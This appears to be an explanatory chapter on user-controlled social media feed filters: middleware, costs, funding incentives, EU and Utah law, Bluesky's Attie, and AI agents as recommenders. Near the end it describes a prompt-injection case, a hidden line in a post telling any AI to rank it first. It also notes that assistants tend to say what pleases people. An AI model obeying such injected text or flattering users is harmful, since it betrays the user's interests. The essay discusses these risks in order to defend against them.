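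## Who runs the filter and who pays for it

Somebody has to run the ranker that moves hostile posts down the nurse's feed and labels the ones it moved. If the platform runs it, the platform can also withdraw it. If a small company runs it, that company needs access to the posts and money to pay its bills. A user-side filter can run in several places, and each gives it different powers:

| Where it runs | Posts it can reach | Who can switch it off, besides the nurse | Main cost | What it learns about the nurse |
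|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the platform | All of them | The platform | Little extra, since the platform already stores and indexes the posts | Little that the platform doesn't already know |
| Middleware, with the platform's permission | Whatever the platform agrees to supply | The platform | Copying and indexing posts | What the nurse sees, perhaps including friends' private posts |
| Custom feed on an open protocol | Every public post on the network | The feed's maker or its host | A server and a share of the indexing | When the nurse opens the feed, plus public likes and follows |
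| Browser extension | Only posts the platform has sent to the browser | The platform, by changing its pages or threatening the developer | Very little, unless it uses a language model | Possibly everything on the pages it can read |
| Personal AI agent | Public pages and whatever the nurse's accounts can open | Any site it visits, and the supplier of its model | A fee for each post the model reads | Requests, reading on every service, perhaps messages too |

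An open protocol is a published standard that any company's software can use to exchange posts. Bluesky runs on one called the AT Protocol.

No place to run the filter is best on every count. The browser extension is the easiest to start, and researchers use it to test new rankings without a platform's permission. However, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension couldn't reach people on their phones. Only the personal agent could compare a journal's website, the local paper and three social networks before choosing tonight's ten items, but it would also hold more information about the nurse than any of the other options.

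### The middleware proposal

The best-known plan for taking filters away from platforms came from a Stanford working group led by political scientist Francis Fukuyama, which proposed a competitive market in middleware in 2020. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Fukuyama believes that large private companies lack the capacity and legitimacy to decide which information to amplify or suppress. Under the proposal, users would pick the middleware companies they trusted. One company might rate the credibility of news sources, and another might limit product searches to goods made in America.

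Fukuyama worried mainly about platforms' political power rather than the time people waste on them. He wanted to stop a few platforms from having an outsized influence without creating a new authority to cleanse political debate, and he accepted that some middleware companies would deliberately spread fake news. A middleware market could therefore succeed on his terms even if some of its most popular products were full of angry political posts.

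Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) updated the plan in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, after a meeting of engineers, academics and campaigners. Fukuyama was among the contributors. They imagine people subscribing to feeds assembled by a newspaper, a sports magazine or a local church, and switching between them as their mood changes. The nurse would only need to trust whoever made a feed, not understand how it worked.

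This plan makes most sense if filters, unlike networks, gain little from size. A network becomes more useful to the nurse as more colleagues and friends join. Doubling its membership from one thousand to two thousand raises the number of possible pairs from about 500,000 to about two million. A rival network with a better feed is of little use to the nurse if no colleagues are on it. But a filter that follows the nurse's written request can work as well for one person as for a million, so many small filters could compete on top of one large network.

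Learned preference models are an exception, because they need other people's data and a filter with ten users has very little. A larger filter also spreads its fixed costs over more users, and how much this matters depends on what it costs to serve each user.

### The cost of scoring 500 posts

Suppose a filter sends the nurse's posts to a language model in batches of 20, each with 1,000 tokens of instructions and preferences. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) If a post takes 150 tokens and its score takes 10, the daily totals are

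posts: 500 × 150 = 75,000 tokens

instructions: 25 × 1,000 = 25,000 tokens

scores: 500 × 10 = 5,000 tokens

The model therefore reads 100,000 tokens a day and writes 5,000. Companies charge separately for the two, and prices differ greatly between models:

| Price per million tokens read / written | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.018 | $6.57 |
| $1 / $5 | $0.125 | $45.63 |
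| $5 / $25 | $0.625 | $228.13 |

The top row shows the 2024 launch price of GPT-4o-mini, the model Kolluri and colleagues used to rate posts for their library of values. The other rows show typical prices of more capable models since then. Prices change often, but the arithmetic is easy to redo.

The cost also depends on how the filter is designed. If it sends the posts one at a time, it repeats the instructions 500 times, and the yearly cost in the top row rises to about $33. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning about each post before scoring it, the cost in the bottom row rises to about $1,140. Most people wouldn't pay that much to have their feed sorted, but many might pay $7.

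A small filter can't afford to score every post. Hogg and colleagues put the number of items posted on X at perhaps 500 million a day, and applying the nurse's request to all of them would cost $18,000 a day at the lowest price in the table. The filter therefore needs a cheap way to find its 500 candidates, which means copying and indexing a great many posts that the nurse will never see.

Suppose that work costs $200,000 a year, an invented figure, and that scoring costs $7 per user:

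| Users | Indexing, per user | Scoring, per user | Total per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200 | $7 | $207 |
| 10,000 | $20 | $7 | $27 |
| 100,000 | $2 | $7 | $9 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $7 | $7.20 |

On these figures, a filter's size greatly affects its cost per user up to about 100,000 users and hardly affects it after that. If twenty small filters with 10,000 users each shared an index and split its $200,000 cost, the total would fall from $27 per user to $8. Bluesky's design allows this, since a few independent services can do the indexing for many small feeds. So the claim about size seems roughly right for filters that follow written requests, as long as someone provides a shared index. It is much less convincing for video, where the volume of data is far greater.

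### What the critics object to

*Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control* (2025) traces the middleware proposal to reformers who want to return to the internet's founding principles of interoperability and end-user control. As its title indicates, the paper considers the promise of that control illusory. Hogg and colleagues support middleware, but they raise several of the same practical objections in their report.

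The most serious problem is that a platform can cut off any filter that depends on it. Block Party, a popular tool that let people on Twitter block or mute harassers in bulk, had paying customers but shut down after losing access to Twitter's data. An earlier service for sharing lists of blocked accounts ended when Twitter stopped letting people export the lists. A calmer feed may reduce the time the nurse spends looking at the platform's advertisements, which gives the platform a reason to cut off the company that provides it.

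Supporters reply that opening a platform can be profitable. Hogg and colleagues compare social networks to the iPhone, which launched with about a dozen apps made by Apple or under contract to it. Steve Jobs didn't want outside apps at first, but they made the phone more useful and increased demand for it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because apps give people another reason to buy a phone, while a good filter may lead them to close the feed. Critics also object to the share of developers' sales that Apple takes. A platform that opened itself to middleware could similarly charge filters so much that only those selling advertisements survived.

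Friends' data is a harder problem. If the nurse lets a filter read their Facebook feed, the filter also receives posts that friends meant only for friends. A cousin who writes about a miscarriage has not agreed to send that post to a company the nurse chose. The filter could ignore private posts, but then it couldn't help with a large part of the feed.

One solution is to run the filter's software on the platform's servers and rank the posts there, so that the company that wrote the software never receives them. This would also save a small company the expense of copying and indexing the posts. But the platform would have to build something like a cloud computing service for its competitors, and Hogg and colleagues doubt that it would do so without a share of the revenue or a legal order. The platform could still switch the software off.

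Another solution divides the work between a few closely supervised companies that hold private data and a larger number of lightly supervised ones that rank it. This seems more practical, but someone still has to decide which companies qualify. Hogg and colleagues suggest that certification bodies could also measure whether a filter connects or divides people, and warn users about filters that do badly. A filter might then lose its certificate for showing contemptuous content to a user who asked for it.

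Middleware can also leave other people worse off. Software that hides abuse from the nurse does not remove it from other people's screens, so colleagues may still read a false rumour that the nurse can no longer see and answer.

Demand may be the weakest part of the proposal. In 2021 Fukuyama could point to only one company offering the kind of service he proposed, NewsGuard, whose browser plug-in rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news sources. He wondered whether there were enough customers and suggested that the government might have to make platforms share advertising revenue with middleware companies.

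Later experience is more encouraging. Bluesky's users have made tens of thousands of feeds, and MySky has a sizeable daily audience. But Bluesky's users had already chosen a network that advertises its choice of feeds, and many came because they were unhappy with X. People who stay on Instagram may care less about who ranks their posts. Defaults would help here too, because a hospital or professional association could offer a ready-made filter that the nurse only had to accept.

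### How money brings drift back

A filter without advertising still has an owner, who needs income and usually wants more users. Different sources of income give the owner different incentives.

Subscriptions are probably the safest source of funding, because the operator earns nothing from an extra hour of use. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the content that maximises engagement gives the user no benefit, and few people would knowingly pay for that. The operator's income depends on how long people stay subscribed. If the fee is $5 a month and 5 per cent of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $100. If only 4 per cent leave, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $125.

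The operator can keep subscribers by choosing better posts, but also by making the filter a habit, sending notifications to remind them it exists, or preventing them from taking their preferences elsewhere. On some evenings, the most helpful thing to tell the nurse may be that there is no new research. After a few such evenings, the nurse may wonder what the $5 is for. Padding the feed with weaker studies would make the service look busier and might well reduce cancellations.

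An operator funded by subscriptions also has a reason to spend less on scoring. In the table of prices, moving from a $1 model to a $0.15 model saves $39 per user per year, nearly two thirds of the $60 fee. Ranking by clicks would save even more, so the operator could drift back to ranking by engagement just to cut costs.

Growth causes a different kind of drift, which the technologist Ivan Vendrov described in a 2023 essay, *The Tyranny of the Marginal User*. A company that wants more daily users, he argues, will design for the person who is only just willing to use its product. That person has little patience and doesn't want to write a request or adjust a slider. Committed users will put up with a worse product for some time, so the harm to them doesn't show up in the number of daily users. Vendrov's example is the dating site OkCupid, which replaced long profiles with swiping through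 photographs.

An invented example shows how this could happen to a filter that sells no advertising. The filter has 8,000 committed users, who each get a value of 10 from it every evening. Its designers replace the box for written requests with a ready-made feed of popular posts. The committed users stay but now get 8 each, and 1,000 casual users join and get 1 each. Daily users rise by 12.5 per cent, while the total value falls from 80,000 to 65,000.

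Investors can make this more likely. A filter with 20,000 subscribers paying $5 a month takes in $1.2 million a year, which could support a small team. Venture capital funds generally need a few of their companies to become very large, so for them a stable business of that size is close to a failure. Graze, which helps people build and host Bluesky feeds and sell sponsored posts in them, raised $1 million from investors in 2025. That is a small sum for a technology company, and it pays for tools that many feed makers want. But its investors expect growth, and an unpaid curator doesn't face that pressure.

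Sponsored posts again tie the feed maker's income to how much people read. Suppose 10,000 people read a custom feed each day, each sees 35 posts, and 2 per cent of the posts are advertisements. At an assumed $5 per thousand views, the resulting 7,000 advertising views earn the maker $35 a day. If readers stay for 50 posts, the maker earns $50. The maker therefore has the same incentive as the platform to keep people reading, on a smaller scale. There is also a separate risk that a sponsor secretly buys a recommendation. A flat monthly sponsorship fee would weaken the incentive to keep people reading, at least until the contract came up for renewal and the sponsor asked about the audience.

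AI assistants face the same choice. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026 and said they wouldn't influence its answers. That separation is harder to check in an assistant than in a feed. Readers can easily ignore a labelled advertisement under a list of studies, but it's much harder to notice when an assistant describes one company's wound dressing a little more warmly than another's. Assistants also already tend to say what pleases people.

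Donations and grants avoid most of these pressures but may not last. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, accepts donations. Grants support Gobo, a research project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that lets people filter posts from several networks. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, was an important early funder of Bluesky. Hogg and colleagues warn that rich backers may gain improper influence over public debate. They also discuss cooperatives, which their users own. A cooperative's members could vote to keep the request box, although the casual users might eventually outnumber the committed ones.

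They also mention reducing users' fees in return for feedback. This might solve the shortage of survey answers that makes it hard to train a filter on anything but clicks. Some people would answer carelessly to get the discount, so the operator would do better to pay for a few ratings a week than for every one.

### What the law requires

European law gives the nurse a choice between the platform's own feeds. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains the three relevant articles of the Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires platforms to be open about how their recommender systems work and to give people control over them. Article 38 adds a duty to offer a feed without profiling, and Article 25 prohibits dark patterns.

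The Dutch case about Meta's habit of switching people back to the profiled feed was an early test of these duties. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought it in September 2025, shortly before a national election:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | Amsterdam's district court gives Meta two weeks to keep users' choice of feed and make the option easy to find. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €5 million |
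| 28 October 2025 | The appeal court suspends enforcement until the end of the year |
| 29 October 2025 | The Netherlands votes |
| 6 January 2026 | Meta makes the changes for about 96 per cent of users |
| 10 March 2026 | The appeal court upholds the order and raises the limit on penalties to €10 million |
| 21 May 2026 | Bits of Freedom announces that Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court |

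Bits of Freedom won, but the remedy came ten weeks after the election that had made the case urgent. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta no longer disputed in that appeal that it had broken the law, though it still disagrees and intends to argue the point in full proceedings. The penalty would stop growing after 100 days, which may not deter a company as rich as Meta. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million.

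The order applies only in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that if Meta wins in the Supreme Court, Dutch users may go back to the version used in the rest of the European Union. As of July 2026 the European Commission, the Act's main enforcer against the largest platforms, had not published an official interpretation of what the choice of feed must look like. It has been more active against addictive design. In July it issued preliminary findings against Meta, partly over highly personalised recommendations, and in November it acted against TikTok's main feed, as reported in Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

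A chronological feed without profiling would help the nurse somewhat, because it would show posts from the three nursing journals as the journals published them. But it wouldn't help the nurse choose which posts to read, and the right to a different feed doesn't include the right to use one's own filter. Bits of Freedom also complained that users who chose the unprofiled feed lost useful functions. The courts didn't order Meta to restore those functions, because the group hadn't made that a formal claim.

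The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026, takes a different approach. It requires social media companies to provide an interface through which users can share their personal data, including their connections, posts, comments and reactions, with other services using an open protocol. Harvard's Ash Center lists two such protocols, the AT Protocol and ActivityPub (used by Threads and Mastodon), among those that already exist. A similar federal bill, the ACCESS Act, has stalled in Congress several times.

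The Act would mainly help the nurse by giving a new filter a record of past likes and follows, but it would give the filter few posts to rank. Third parties can get a user's posts only if that user permits it, and the Act defines a "user" as someone located in Utah. A filter for a nurse in Salt Lake City would therefore need permission from each author, and the Act gives authors in other states no right to let third parties get their posts. Companies may also keep their ranking systems and anything they have inferred about a person. The nurse could transfer a record of clicks but not the platform's conclusion that the nurse enjoys political arguments, though losing that conclusion may not matter much.

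The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which take effect on 1 July 2027, require continuous, real-time sharing and let people move only part of their data. A friend will have to consent before their information moves as part of someone else's record, and other people's replies to the nurse's posts will no longer count as the nurse's data. These changes protect the cousin's privacy but make the nurse's record less complete. No company has to receive data under the amendments, so a new filter could still refuse the nurse's history.

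Utah's consumer protection division has to enforce the Act within its existing budget and can impose fines of up to $2,500 for each violation. The total could be large if the division counted every affected user as a separate violation. The division doesn't appear to have fined anyone yet.

People who build browser extensions in the United States face a different uncertainty, because a platform may sue them. Ethan Zuckerman, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to build Unfollow Everything 2.0, an extension that would empty a Facebook user's feed by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages at once. Facebook had threatened the developer of an earlier tool that did the same thing. In 2024 Zuckerman asked a federal court to declare in advance that Section 230, the law best known for protecting platforms from liability for users' posts, also protected tools like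 his.

Part of Section 230 covers software that helps people restrict access to material they find objectionable. *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), from the digital rights group EFF, argued that Congress had meant to protect technologies that empower users. The judge dismissed the case in November 2024 because Zuckerman hadn't yet built his browser extension, but left him free to sue again. Her ruling didn't settle whether the law protects such an extension, so a developer would have to finish one, and perhaps risk a lawsuit, to find out.

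An independent filter most needs a dependable supply of posts from the large platforms, and none of these laws provides one. For now, filter operators can expect a dependable supply of posts only on the open protocols.

### Attie

Attie is Bluesky's own attempt to combine an open protocol with an AI assistant. Jay Graber stepped back from running Bluesky to build it and presented it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). It is a separate app that uses Anthropic's Claude, and it was invitation-only at launch. A sample request on its website, quoted in Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*, asks for electronic music and experimental sound.

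heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds* reports that the user describes the posts they want and quotes Graber as saying "the coding agent builds the feed you described". That wording suggests the model writes the feed's rule and ordinary software applies it. If so, Attie should be cheap to run, because a model wouldn't have to read every post, but it would bring back the errors that keyword rules make.

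*Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* welcomes Attie more for letting people who don't write code make feeds than for its AI. Hosting services such as SkyFeed had already made feed-making somewhat easier, but an assistant that could also explain a rule in plain words and correct it on request would be a real improvement for feed makers who don't understand their own filters.

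Attie can work with every public post on its network, which an assistant for Instagram couldn't do. But it isn't independent, because Bluesky, the company behind the network, also makes the filter, and another company supplies the model. People sign in with the account they already use for other apps on the protocol, so a competitor could offer them a similar assistant without making them give up their contacts. That may protect Attie's users more than any promise from Bluesky.

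### Agents as recommenders

In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and colleagues argue that today's recommenders encourage mass surveillance, concentrate power in platforms, rely on a narrow view of people as bundles of behaviour, and weaken users' control over their own attention. They want researchers to develop agents that find and select content according to the preferences and values people express in ordinary language.

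Their argument about behaviour is the most persuasive. A language model can apply "less political anger, but keep my colleagues' complaints about staffing" without first tracking the nurse's clicks on 10,000 posts. It can also explain its choice and accept a correction. It will still misread some of what the nurse wants, and the nurse will leave other things out, as the studies of written requests show.

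The argument about surveillance is only partly convincing. An agent doesn't need millions of people's click histories, but it may hold a detailed account of one person's worries, politics and health. A gambler's agent needs information about the gambling to block it. If the operator stores that account on its servers, it has information a betting company would pay for.

Power over what people read might also move to model companies instead of users. If most people's agents used models from three companies, a small change to one model could alter what hundreds of millions of people read. This power would be considerable, but less secure than Facebook's, because model companies compete and switching between them is easier than leaving a social network.

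Lazar and colleagues recognise several technical obstacles, including the cost of computation and the difficulty of finding good candidates. They also mention prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions meant to take control of it. Someone could add a line to a post, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to rank the post first and describe it as essential reading. This can't work on an engagement feed because the feed doesn't follow instructions in posts.

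### Keeping an agent loyal

A loyal agent ranks posts by what the nurse wants on reflection, even when someone else would gain from a different order. The nurse can't tell whether the agent is loyal just by reading the feed, because a disloyal choice may look reasonable.

The agent's operator could charge the nurse and agree in the contract not to take money from anyone whose material it ranks, which would rule out product commissions as well as advertising. This promise is more useful if outsiders can test it. In one fairly simple test, a tester takes 100 posts about wound dressings, replaces each manufacturer's name with an invented one, and asks the agent to score both sets. If posts about one company consistently score two points lower without its name, the agent is favouring the name.

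The nurse should also be able to switch agents. If the agent records the nurse's preferences in a plain document, the nurse can read it, correct it and give it to a competing agent. The nurse could also run two agents for a week and compare their choices, which would cost a few extra cents with a cheap model. Switching is much harder if the agent stores what it learns only as numbers the nurse can't read, because the nurse would have to train the next agent from the beginning.

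Prompt injection calls for limits on what the agent can do. The model that reads strangers' posts can be allowed only to return a score from 0 to 10, so that it can't read the nurse's messages or click on anything. A malicious post might then raise its own score, or its neighbours' if the model reads posts in batches, but it couldn't make the agent send the nurse's preferences to its author. Another model, which never sees the posts, can handle the nurse's instructions. These limits make the system less flexible, since the reading model couldn't open a link to check whether a study supported the post about it.

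Suppliers also replace their models, and a new version may score the same posts differently. The operator could keep 100 old posts and score them again after each update, using the same written preferences. If the average for furious political posts rose from 2 to 5, the cause would be the new model, since the posts and the nurse's written preferences had not changed. The operator could then return to the earlier version, if the supplier still offered it, or move to another supplier.

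A law could impose a duty of loyalty on agents' operators, like the one trustees and lawyers already have. This would give the nurse a remedy if an operator secretly sold places in the feed. It would be less useful against an operator that sincerely believed the nurse needed to see more politics, because a court would have to decide what the nurse really wanted, and English judges were reluctant to examine even a problem gambler's state of mind.

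A nurse who trusts no operator could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer. Nobody else would learn what the nurse had asked for or read, and no supplier could suddenly change the model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones, but that probably matters little for sorting posts about nursing. The nurse would have to install and maintain the software, or find a colleague willing to do it. The software would also need to collect posts from platforms, which could refuse to allow it.
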